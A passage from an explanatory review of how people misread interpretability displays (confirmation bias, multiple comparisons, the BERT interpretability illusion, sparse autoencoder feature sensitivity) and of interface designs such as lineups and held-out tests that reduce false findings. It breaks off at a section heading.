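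In one method for exploring large graphs, the user searches for an item and picks a result to start from. The software shows a small part of the graph around it, and the user clicks any item to see more of its surroundings. The researchers demonstrated the method on a graph of more than 300,000 US legal cases joined by 3.3 million citations.

The software decides what to show by giving each item x a score. If y is the starting item and z is the search, the score is

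interest(x) = importance(x) + match(x, z) + closeness(x, y)

An item's importance is the same for every search and could be, for example, the number of links it has. The software displays the starting item, then keeps adding the highest-scoring item linked to anything already on display until the display is full.

This procedure could miss an interesting item that can be reached only through a dull one. Suppose the display has room for three features. The starting feature is linked to B (importance 1) and D (importance 2). B leads to C (importance 10), and D leads to E (importance 2). Going by importance alone, the software adds D and then E, and never reaches C.

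Van Ham and Perer solve this by spreading importance along the links. Each item gets the larger of its own importance and a fixed fraction of its most important neighbour's. If the fraction is one half, B's importance rises from 1 to 5, which is half of C's. The software now adds B and then C.

The same method could work for features if the links represented similarity or influence. A search for "bridge" might open on the Golden Gate Bridge feature with a few of its neighbours, and a larger dictionary would not make the display more crowded. However, the scoring rule would determine what readers saw first, much as the aggregation rule does in an overview. If importance meant how often a feature is active, common features would displace rare ones.

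### Known concepts and unexpected ones

Search is the better starting point for someone looking for a known concept, because they can type its name without knowing where it is on the map. But a search can miss features with poor descriptions, as can the concept lists in SAE Semantic Explorer. A tool can partly avoid this by letting people enter a passage of text and listing the features active on it.

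A map is still useful after a search, because the software could highlight all the matching features on it to show whether they form one group or several. Cockburn and colleagues report that highlighting search results improved people's performance in several experiments. The map doesn't need to show every feature clearly, because the search has already picked out the ones that matter.

Noticing something unexpected is harder with search. People have to choose a term, which biases them towards what they already have in mind, and expanding outward from the result may never lead them to an unrelated part of the dictionary. An overview can reveal a large group of features that nobody would have thought to look for, but it is little help in finding a single odd feature among ten million unless the aggregation rule happens to preserve it.

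Software can help users find unusual features. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2015) describes a way to explore a large graph outward from one item, chosen by the user or by an outlier-detection algorithm. The method then selects neighbours to show based on how unusual their own links are and how closely they resemble items the user has already visited. Starting from the crime comedy *Miss Congeniality*, for example, it suggests the romantic comedy *Pretty Woman* as a surprising relation. A feature browser could do the same and open on a few outliers instead of an empty search box. But it would find only features that are unusual by the chosen measure, so it could miss a feature that has a disturbing meaning but ordinary links.

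The navigation experiments don't show which approach is better for unexpected discoveries, because the researchers told people what to look for and, in the scatterplots, coloured the targets. To test this, researchers could hide a strange group of features in a large dictionary and give people an unrelated task to do with a map, a search box or both. They could then count how many people mentioned the group without being asked, and vary its size to find out how large it must be for an overview to help.

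## Does exploring a display lead people to find what they expect?

People who browse a large dictionary of features can miss real patterns or become convinced of ones that don't exist. Psychologists attribute some of these errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or read evidence in ways that favour a belief already held. A researcher who thinks a feature stands for bridges may test it only on sentences about bridges, or may read a mixed set of examples as mostly about bridges. Even a researcher with no belief about the feature can be misled by opening so many dashboards that one looks meaningful by chance.

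### Testing only the cases that should fit

In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. The students had to work out the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set obeyed it. They announced a rule when they felt sure of it.

The rule was that the numbers increase. Many students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, so they grew more confident in the wrong rule. Only six students got the rule right the first time they announced one. To discover the mistake, a student had to try a set that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

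Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this habit the positive test strategy, in which people test cases they expect to have the property in question. They argued that this is often sensible and isn't the same as wanting to be right. Positive tests expose a guess that is too broad, but not one that is too narrow. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two" and a student had guessed "any increasing numbers", trying 1, 5, 9 would have shown the student at once that the guess was wrong.

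They are also efficient when the property is rare. Neuronpedia's feature for the word "dashboard" is active on 0.003% of tokens, so a researcher who tested it on random text would need about 33,000 tokens to see it active once.

### Reading a display in line with a belief

Wason's students chose their tests badly, but the answers they got were clear. Beliefs can also affect how people read the answers. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) trained online participants to estimate correlations from scatterplots, then showed them four plots with true correlations of 0.4 or 0.6 and axes labelled only X and Y. After an unrelated task, participants saw the same plots with meaningful labels, such as environmental regulations and air quality, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed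 that the two variables rise together.

People overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 when they expected a strong relationship and underestimated it by about as much when they expected none. Two people with opposite beliefs could disagree by about 0.2 about the same plot, which is as large as the difference between the weaker and stronger plots. The effect appeared whether people rated their beliefs before or after seeing the plots. A control group saw meaningless letters both times, which let the researchers rule out repeated viewing as the cause.

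Xiong and colleagues claim only that beliefs change what people report. Viewers might pay more attention to the dots that fit their beliefs, or they might see the plot correctly and then adjust their answer. The question was about the plot, whereas adjusting would be reasonable for a question about air quality in general, because one small plot shouldn't outweigh everything else a person knows. If a researcher's hypothesis has already influenced their reading of a dashboard, treating that reading as new evidence for the hypothesis counts the same belief twice.

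Xiong and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people heard a story explaining one pattern in a chart. The experimenters then told them to ignore the story. People still found that pattern more noticeable than the others, and they expected people who had never heard the story to notice it too. A researcher who has named a feature may likewise overestimate how obvious the name is to others from the examples.

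### Looking until something seems meaningful

Suppose a researcher wants to find features that are more active when a language model lies. They compare 200 features on honest and dishonest answers, using a statistical test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there isn't one. If none of the features has anything to do with lying, the expected number of hits is

200 × 0.05 = 10

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting no hits is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Suppose that five of the features are related to lying and the test detects all five. The other 195 would produce an average of 9.75 false hits, so roughly two thirds of the hits would be false. At the same error rate, a dictionary of 16,384 unrelated features would produce about 819 false hits.

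Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people make false discoveries when they explore data by eye. The 28 participants were university students who had some experience with data tools and had taken introductory statistics. Each spent up to 15 minutes using an interactive charting tool to explore a dataset of 300 or 1,000 records about shoppers or sleep habits. Their task was to report any reliable observations that could help someone understand the wider population.

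The data were artificial. Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, explains that software paired the attributes at random and made the two attributes in each pair correlated, leaving the pairs unrelated to one another. The researchers therefore knew whether a statement such as "age is correlated with purchase amount" was true. Participants made 155 statements that the researchers could check, and the averages per person work out to these totals:

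| Statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a pattern | 28 | 91 |
| There is no pattern | 35 | 1 |

On average, 37.5% of a participant's statements were true. Nearly all the false statements were claims to have found something, and on average 74% of a participant's claims of this kind were false.

The researchers then tested every statement statistically to see how many of the false claims would pass. They corrected the results with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

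| Follow-up | Average share of accepted positive claims that were false |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Test on the data the participant had explored | 11% |
| Test on new data from the same source | About 5% |
| Test on the explored data, counting every comparison the participant had made | About 5% |

Testing the patterns on the same data that participants had explored removed most of the false claims, but the rate of false claims was still about twice the 5% that the procedure is designed to allow. Participants had picked out these patterns because they stood out in those particular records, so patterns that arose by chance were more likely to pass a test on the same records. The correction also covered only the patterns that people reported. To find the rest, the researchers replayed each session with the participant, using video and eye-tracking recordings, and identified 620 unreported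 comparisons, four for every reported one.

Zgraggen illustrates the difference with random data about a charity's donors. An analyst checks ten years, sees that donors were unusually loyal in one of them, and credits that year's thank-you gift. Tested alone, the year has a p-value of 0.028, which is below the usual 5% threshold. Corrected for all ten years, the p-value is 0.306. An interpretability researcher who reads 50 dashboards and reports the two most striking ones has the same problem.

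As Zgraggen warns, the 60% figure shouldn't be taken as a general error rate. In the shopping data, only six of the 66 possible pairs of the 12 attributes were related, so a person who picked a pair at random and called it related would have been wrong 91% of the time. People also couldn't use common sense about shopping or sleep to find the related pairs, because those pairs were chosen at random.

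*Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) adds that participants lost nothing by reporting a false pattern, and that the charts did not show uncertainty. It contrasts the result with a study by Battle and Heer in which people answered specific questions about data and got at most 25% wrong.

In their own experiment, Sarma and colleagues showed 180 people 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time. Each graph represented the profits of 20 of the 200 shops in a region, and people had to decide whether the region as a whole was profitable. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly marking one as profitable. Even so, people who saw the raw data points made more false positives than they would have by running an ordinary statistical test on every region without correcting for multiple comparisons. People who saw the uncertainty in each average made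 fewer. The penalties didn't solve the problem, but every group faced them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

### Is looking at a graph a statistical test?

The count of 620 unreported comparisons treats each one as a statistical test. In *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, Hullman and Gelman (2021) object that graphs and tests don't match one to one. Someone looking at a scatterplot can notice clumps, skewness or a steady rise all at once, and may not know that they expected any of these to be absent until one appears. So there is no definite number of tests to correct for. Hullman and Gelman also point out that the usual null hypothesis, a difference of exactly zero, is often implausible before anyone looks at the data.

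They propose treating a graph as a check on a statistical model. On this view, a viewer has some process in mind that could have produced the data, imagines what its results would look like, and compares them with the graph. In the Bayesian version, y is the observed data, θ stands for unknown quantities such as an average, and yʳᵉᵖ is an imagined new dataset of the same size:

p(yʳᵉᵖ | y) = ∫ p(yʳᵉᵖ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

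The term p(θ | y) combines what the viewer believed beforehand with what the data show. The formula then gives the datasets to expect if the model is right. For example, an analyst who sees a roughly symmetrical histogram of hours slept may compare it with a bell curve and notice that fewer people sleep very long hours than the curve predicts. This shows where the model fails, which is more useful than learning that some null hypothesis is false. A significance test is a special case in which the model includes no effect.

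Hullman and Gelman offer this as a theory to guide design and research. They doubt that all users imagine such distributions, and they accept that software built on the idea could overwhelm people. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, also consider more than the number of tests. Their title uses Gelman and Loken's phrase for the many small choices an analyst makes, any of which could have been different with different data.

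The objection weakens the claim that designers can correct for false findings in exploration by counting comparisons. It doesn't affect the finding that most of the students' claims were false, because the researchers scored those claims against the known truth. It also doesn't apply to the researcher who screens 200 features with software, because the number of tests is known exactly in that case.

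A person reading dashboards needs to know what a page would look like if the feature meant nothing. This question, which comes from Hullman and Gelman, is more useful than asking how many pages the person has opened.

### What a list of top examples leaves out

Someone reading a feature dashboard proposes a description of the feature and checks it against the top examples. The description can be wrong in two ways:

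| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the description** | Agrees with the description | Description is too broad |
| **Text doesn't fit** | Description is too narrow | Agrees with the description |

The top examples all come from the left-hand column. If one of them doesn't fit the description, the description is too narrow. But adding more top examples can't show that it is too broad, because the list leaves out every text on which the feature was inactive.

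Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 passages about bridges, and a feature is active on 300 passages, all of them about bridges. If the dashboard shows only passages where the feature is active, every example supports the label "bridges", yet the feature misses 70% of the passages about them. Even an open-minded reader would accept the label, because the dashboard leaves out the passages the feature misses.

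Readers who type in their own text can also make Wason's mistake. Someone who tries only sentences about bridges samples only the top row of the table. They may discover that the feature ignores some bridges, but not that it also responds to tunnels. Readers who use both the examples and their own sentences can find both kinds of error, although the strongest examples may not include tunnels.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

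Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how convincing a list of top examples can be when the description is wrong. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through it and took the 768 numbers that its last layer used to represent each sentence. They scored a sentence x along a direction v by the dot product

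x · v

For a single neuron, v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is just that neuron's activation. The researchers then read the highest-scoring sentences from each dataset. For neuron 221, they found:

| Source of the sentences | Examples among the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
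| Novels | A character taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone who looked only at the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a neuron for song meanings. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

To check that they weren't imagining the patterns, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences to count.

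| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were mostly real, since they were far more common there than in random sentences. They also covered more of the ten sentences, nearly seven on average compared with five. But a reader can't conclude from such a pattern that the neuron stands for it, because a direction chosen at random produced patterns just as often. In BERT, the top ten examples for a meaningless feature can share a pattern, though a reader probably assumes they would be unrelated.

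Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours with similar meanings. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest in a given direction differ between datasets. The third cause they name is annotator error.

Some of the patterns did reflect a trend along the direction, but only within one dataset. The researchers looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily as a neuron's activation increased. They found such a trend for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

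The study covered only BERT, an older model, and mostly its last layer. Random directions in BERT may also be a poor guide to how often sparse autoencoder features mislead, since those features are active on few inputs. However, the finding that an interpretation can depend on the dataset points to a risk for any dashboard that draws all its examples from one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

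### Features that stay silent when they should be active

A feature's top examples can't show how often it fails to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later measured this for sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they collected 15 activating passages, asked a language model to write ten new texts like them, and counted how many activated the feature. They didn't give the language model a description of the feature, so a bad description couldn't cause a low score.

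They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested scored well. But of 1,347 features rated highly interpretable in an automated test, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those were active on at most a fifth. The dashboards for these features would look clear, but the labels would overstate what the features respond to.

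With only ten texts per feature, some features will score low by chance. If all 1,347 features truly responded to 85% of similar texts, and the ten texts were independent, about 13 features would still score half or less. Chance could therefore account for some of the 82, but hardly any of the 23.

The researchers also checked whether the new texts had failed to activate a feature because they weren't really similar to its genuine examples. They compared the failed texts with genuine examples without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the genuine ones as indistinguishable.

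Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. For the same layer of the same model, it was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. The Arabic-script feature that was inactive on the prefix "al-" is probably a similar case.

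The extent of the problem is uncertain because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and those that stopped being active when the surrounding text was cut short. This removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries and may have favoured simple ones.

Low sensitivity matters most when someone draws a conclusion from a feature being inactive. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" is inactive, a researcher may conclude that the model didn't recognize a request as harmful, even though the feature covers only some harmful requests. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) describe the opposite error, in which a feature is active where its label doesn't apply. They tested sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1 and also had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart.

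### Evidence about interpretability researchers themselves

The experiments that measured bias directly tested students on number rules (Wason), online workers on scatterplots (Xiong and colleagues), and students on tables of invented data (Zgraggen and colleagues). It is reasonable to infer that interpretability researchers make the same mistakes with dashboards, but these experiments did not test that.

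The BERT study comes closest to a direct measurement, because the researchers were their own annotators. They saw a pattern in about a third of the sets of random sentences, counting each annotator's judgement separately. This measures how readily researchers find something in common among ten sentences, but not whether they favour what they expect, since they had no hypothesis about any particular set. The sensitivity scores measure features, so they show how a reader could go wrong but not how many readers do.

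In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a broader tendency among researchers to assume that a behaviour is organized at the level where their method gave promising results, whether neurons, features or circuits, without checking the others. They argue that researchers should treat the choice of level as a hypothesis too, and cite cases from neuroscience and machine learning in which one level proved misleading. They don't measure how common the tendency is.

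Researchers could test for belief effects by adapting the scatterplot experiment. They could show interpretability researchers the same ten passages with different feature descriptions, or with none, and ask how many of the passages share a meaning. Including a description would be closer to normal practice, because many dashboards print an automatically written label beside the examples. Their readers therefore start with a belief that the BERT annotators did not have.

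## Which interface designs reduce false findings?

The researchers who studied BERT mixed sets of random sentences with real sets and hid which was which. This showed them how easily they saw patterns in the random sentences. Statisticians use the same precaution in a test called a lineup. Other designs have people state what they expect before they see the data, show them what a model would predict, or check findings afterwards. Nearly all the evidence for these designs comes from studies of ordinary charts.

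### Hiding the real plot among decoys

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, named the lineup after the police procedure. It has four steps:

1. State a null hypothesis, for example that two variables are unrelated.
2. Generate 19 datasets for which it is true. For a scatterplot, software can shuffle one variable's values among the points, which breaks any link between the variables but keeps the values themselves.
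3. Plot all 20 datasets in the same way, with the real one in a random position.
4. Ask someone who has never seen the real data to pick the plot that looks most different.

The viewer tries to pick the real plot out of a set that also contains 19 randomly generated decoys. If the null hypothesis is true, the real plot is random too, so the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, and a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The viewer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether to look for clumps, curves or outliers, or count how many patterns they considered, because the decoys could show any of these by chance too. A wrong pick doesn't prove that there is no pattern, since the viewer may have missed it.

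Several viewers give a more precise result. If K people each have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, the probability that at least k of them do so is

P(X ≥ k) = Σⱼ₌ₖᴷ C(K, j) (0.05)ʲ (0.95)ᴷ⁻ʲ

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j viewers from K. With five viewers and two correct picks, it is easiest to subtract the chances of no correct picks and of exactly one:

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 1 − 0.7738 − 0.2036 ≈ 0.023

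This calculation assumes the viewers choose independently, which isn't quite true if they all see the same lineup. One panel may look odd by chance and attract most of them. Suppose each viewer picks at random between the two most eye-catching panels. The real plot then has a 10% chance of being one of those two, and the probability of two or more correct picks rises to about 0.08. Giving each viewer different decoys helps, but everyone still sees the same real plot.

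Adjusting for dependence within a lineup can raise the p-value substantially. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) reports a lineup in which 11 of 73 people picked the real plot. The simple formula gives a p-value of about 0.001, but the paper's adjusted value is 0.0171. *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, by VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues, offers a calculation that lets some decoys be more attractive than others.

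*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) describes an experiment by Majumder, Hofmann and Cook in which viewers using lineups detected the effect of a single variable about as reliably as a t-test. When a suitable numerical test exists, it is usually the better choice. Lineups are most useful when there isn't one. For example, there is no standard test for whether ten passages of text share a meaning.

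The main difficulties with lineups are finding viewers and making good decoys. Analysts can take their own lineup only once, because afterwards they may recognize the real plot. Decoys can also be too easy to rule out. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) points out that shuffling values on a map destroys the usual resemblance between neighbouring areas, so the real map stands out even if it shows nothing new.

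Wickham, Cook and colleagues (2010) also describe a simpler exercise called the Rorschach, in which people practise on random plots. In one example, nine histograms supposedly show how accurately 500 people performed nine tasks. The data all come from a uniform distribution, in which every level of accuracy is equally likely, yet readers can easily find peaks and gaps to explain. The exercise shows people how often they see patterns in noise, but doesn't test a particular finding. Wickham and colleagues suggest sometimes including the real plot so that people don't become complacent.

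### Drawing an expectation before seeing the data

Koonchanok and colleagues tested whether people make fewer false discoveries if they first draw what they expect. They asked 80 online workers about 16 relationships, such as the one between programmers' income and free time. Half the participants began each question by tilting a trend line to show the relationship they expected and indicating how uncertain they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot of 9 or 40 points and described what they thought the true relationship was. The researchers knew the answers because they had generated the points, and six of the 16 scatterplots were misleading.

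| | Drew an expectation first | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusions | 54% | 44.5% |
| Share of claimed relationships that were false | 47.2% | 53.5% |

The paper's 12% reduction in false discoveries is relative. The absolute reduction was 6.3 percentage points, and nearly half the relationships people claimed to find were still false. The improvement in correct conclusions was statistically significant, but the researchers report no significance test for false discoveries. Drawing took hardly any extra time.

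The choice of questions may have exaggerated the benefit. The researchers asked 40 other people what they believed about each relationship, then set the true answer to match the average belief, so someone who ignored the scatterplots and relied on common sense would have done well. A researcher looking at an unfamiliar feature has no such reliable expectation.

People who drew first were also less willing to trust the 40-point samples, which were never misleading. One of them decided that "the sample is wrong in some sense" because it didn't match their belief. This suggests that stating a belief can make people less willing to change it, but the evidence is weak because each person saw only two samples of that size.

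In a follow-up, all 120 participants drew what they expected the data to show. Some then saw the points that contradicted their drawing marked in red, and others saw a band showing the uncertainty in the sample. Neither addition significantly improved participants' conclusions.

### Comparing the data with a model's predictions

In *EVM* (Exploratory Visual Modeling), Kale, Guo and colleagues (2023) built a charting tool that applies Hullman and Gelman's idea of a graph as a model check. Suppose an analyst thinks that study time explains how often students miss school. The analyst specifies one statistical model with study time and one without it. EVM fits both to the data and shows animated samples of their predictions beside a chart of the real data. If the two sets of predictions look alike, study time adds little to the model.

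Twelve data analysts used the tool for 25 minutes without model checks, then for 25 minutes with them on a different dataset. Five began to think more carefully about how the data could have arisen, for example by considering natural limits on the values. Two others only tried to make the predictions look like the data, without considering what the relationships meant, and two were distracted by how the software worked. Two analysts spent so long improving their models that they neglected most of the dataset.

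A model check can show that an explanation fails without showing why. All 12 participants started with a normal distribution, although the quantities they were modelling could not fall below zero. The checks showed that something was wrong. Nearly all of them first tried adding more variables, and all but one eventually realized that the distribution was part of the problem.

The study consisted of interviews about how people work and did not measure false findings. Everyone used the checks second, so practice may account for some of the change. EVM also compares a model with the same data it was fitted to, so a flexible model can match noise. Kale and colleagues recommend adding held-out data in future versions.

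### Counting every view as a test

A tool can keep a running statistical account of the charts people look at, instead of changing how they look at them. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) presents AWARE, a system that treats almost every filtered chart as a hypothesis test. If a user filters census data to people who earn more than $50,000 and looks at the split between men and women, AWARE tests whether that split differs from the one in the whole dataset. Unfiltered charts don't count by default, and users can change or delete any test.

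Standard corrections don't suit this kind of exploration. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but nobody knows that number until the user stops testing. A version that halves the threshold after each test avoids this problem, but by the tenth test the threshold is about 0.00005, so it would miss most real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Zgraggen and colleagues applied after their participants had finished, requires the complete list of p-values. If a user's only test has a p-value of 0.04, the finding is significant under the procedure. If the next test has a p-value of 0.5, the threshold for the smaller value drops from 0.05 to 0.025, and the first finding is no longer significant. A user who had already built on it would have to revisit that work.

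An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. People exploring data choose each comparison based on what the last chart showed, so they violate this condition, and counting their tests can't correct for it.

AWARE uses alpha-investing, a method that gives the user a budget for errors. The budget usually starts at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Each test has its own threshold αⱼ. If the p-value is above αⱼ, the budget falls by αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ). Otherwise, the test counts as a discovery and the budget rises by 0.05.

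One version subtracts a tenth of the starting budget for every failed test, which sets the significance threshold at about 0.0047. Ten failures in a row would use up the budget, but one discovery would add enough to cover about ten more failures. Earlier decisions never change. When the budget runs out, the user is supposed to stop exploring, and Zhao and colleagues admit that this would be hard to explain.

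In simulations, the method kept the average rate of false discoveries to about 5% or less. But the simulations and the analysis assume that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when each view leads to the next. Zhao and colleagues also replayed hypotheses from a user study, but they did not test whether people who use AWARE draw fewer false conclusions. Hullman and Gelman's objection that a chart doesn't correspond to one definite test applies here too.

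### Keeping some data back

Another option is to explore one part of the data and test the findings on the rest. This addresses the problem of choosing comparisons after seeing the data, because the held-out data didn't influence the choice.

However, splitting the data makes real effects harder to find. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a test on the full dataset would detect a real difference 99% of the time, but a test on half the data would detect it only 87% of the time. If a finding has to pass in both halves, the chance drops to 0.87² ≈ 0.76. An analyst who explores by eye and runs only the final test still has an 87% chance of detecting the difference, provided they noticed the pattern.

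Held-out data don't remove the need to correct for multiple tests. If 25 false hypotheses each have to pass a 5% test in both halves, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁵ ≈ 0.06

which is above 5%. De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *VizRec*, add that analysts can't treat anything as a finding until they have validated it, although exploration usually depends on one observation leading to another.

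They also warn that software that recommends interesting charts may check thousands of them in seconds and show the user only the best few. An ordinary test of a recommended chart doesn't account for all the others that were checked. A tool that ranked a million features and showed only the top few would have the same problem, so the correction for multiple comparisons should cover all million.

Held-out data are easier to get in interpretability than in most fields. To test a description of a feature, a researcher can usually run more text through the model instead of splitting a fixed dataset, though rare features require a lot of text. The new text should also come from a different source. More Quora questions would only have reinforced the impression that BERT's neuron 221 was about song meanings.

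### Applying these ideas to interpretability displays

A dashboard could hide a feature's automatic label and show researchers only some of the examples. They would write a description of the feature and use it to predict which new passages activate the feature, and the dashboard would then reveal the answers. The written description makes it harder for them to reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. Asking what they expect before they see any examples would achieve little, because they would have nothing to base their expectations on.

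A feature's page should show examples from every activation level, including zero. If the activations run from 0 to 10, the page could show five passages from each fifth of that range and five where the feature is inactive. It should also show how common each level is, because equal numbers of examples would make rare levels look as important as common ones.

Some of the inactive passages should be near misses, which fit the description but don't activate the feature. Random inactive passages are usually about something unrelated, so they give readers no reason to doubt a description that is too broad. A language model could write passages to fit the description, and the software could keep only those that don't activate the feature. These passages show how a description fails but not how often, so the page should also state how many passages the model wrote and how many activated the feature.

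An interface can test the interpretability method itself by using a randomized network as a decoy. The software makes a copy of the network with random numbers in place of the trained weights, runs the method on both versions, and displays the outputs side by side. If they look equally meaningful, the trained network's output is not evidence of anything it learned. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) cites earlier work warning that interpretability methods are prone to "dead salmon" artifacts, named after a brain-imaging demonstration in which uncorrected statistics seemed to show activity in a dead fish.

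The baseline determines what the comparison can show. Like the shuffled map, a network with random weights may be too easy to tell from a trained one. The BERT study's random directions were a stricter baseline because they came from the trained network itself.

Displays of circuits also need to show how much the result varies between runs. Méloux and colleagues traced circuits in three small language models on three standard tasks. For each, they created 100 datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and ran the tracing method on every dataset. The number of edges that two circuits shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.561. Two circuits with 20 edges each would have about this score if they shared 14 or 15 edges.

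Changing the method's settings could make even more difference. On one task, a circuit found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. The study used one family of fast approximate methods, which added noise. But even exact measurements of a connection's effect varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the average effect.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8. Two circuits of 20 edges would need to share at least 18 to exceed that threshold. A display could also shade each edge by the share of runs in which it appeared, so that readers could tell consistent edges from those that appear only in some runs. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (2026) compares uncertainty displays to confidence intervals, and lineups to hypothesis tests. An uncertainty display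 shows the possible outcomes within one plot, while a lineup spreads them across several. Readers could also flip through circuits from individual runs to see whether certain edges tend to appear together.

The evidence that these changes would help readers is mostly indirect:

| Change to the interface | Closest evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Lineup of feature examples | Lineups of ordinary statistical plots |
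| Description written before the answers appear | Online workers drawing expected trends on scatterplots |
| Examples from every activation level | None in these studies |
| Near-miss negatives | None in these studies |
| Random baseline beside the real result | BERT researchers judging sentence sets without knowing their source |
| Variation across runs | None; Méloux and colleagues measured circuits, not readers |

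Only the BERT study used material from a language model, and it did not test whether adding a random baseline to a dashboard leads other people to write better descriptions.

### A feature dashboard as a lineup

Suppose a researcher thinks a feature responds to bridges. The redesigned dashboard opens with 20 unlabelled panels. One shows the five passages that activate the feature most strongly, and each of the other 19 shows the five that score highest along a random direction in the same layer. Viewers pick the panel whose passages seem to have the most in common and describe what those passages share.

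The panels must not differ in any other way. A sparse feature is active on few tokens, but a random direction gives almost every token a score, so ordinary highlighting would reveal which panel is real. The dashboard therefore highlights only the highest-scoring token in each passage, in the same colour, and hides the histogram and the lists of output words. All the passages come from the same dataset.

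The decoys also have to be selected the same way as the feature. If the researcher chose the feature as the most striking of 50, each decoy should be the most striking of 50 random directions. Otherwise the real panel could stand out just because the researcher had more candidates to choose from.

Imagine that three of five viewers pick the real panel. The simple formula gives a probability of about 0.001, before any adjustment for dependence. This is good evidence that the passages have more in common than those from random directions, but it doesn't show that "bridges" is the right description. To test that, the dashboard shows a viewer who wrote "bridges" 25 new passages in random order and asks which ones activate the feature. The results might look like this:

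| New passages | Feature active | Viewer expected it to be active |
|---|---|---|
| 5 with strong activation | 5 | 5 |
| 5 with medium activation | 5 | 4 |
| 5 with weak activation | 5 | 1 |
| 5 near misses | 0 | 4 |
| 5 unrelated | 0 | 0 |

The viewer now sees the answers. Most of the weak examples are about tunnels and ferries, so the description was too narrow. The near misses are about small footbridges, so it was also too broad. The viewer might revise it to "major transport crossings" and would then need another set of passages to test the new description.

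If each passage is 15 words long, the lineup contains 1,500 words and takes about six minutes to read. Five viewers would need half an hour per feature, or more than 8,000 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features. A lab could save time by using one viewer per feature, but then about 5% of meaningless features would pass by chance. Lineups make more sense for only those features on which an important conclusion depends, such as a feature that researchers want to use as a warning sign of deception.

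## How often are explanation displays tested with people, and do they help?

Researchers have not yet tried lineups and similar safeguards on most interpretability displays, and many displays already in use have had little testing with anyone but their designers. This is a problem throughout explainable AI (XAI), the broad field that develops ways to explain a model's behaviour to people. Estimates of the share of XAI papers that include a test with people range from under 1% to about 20%, largely because they used different search methods.

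### How many papers include a test

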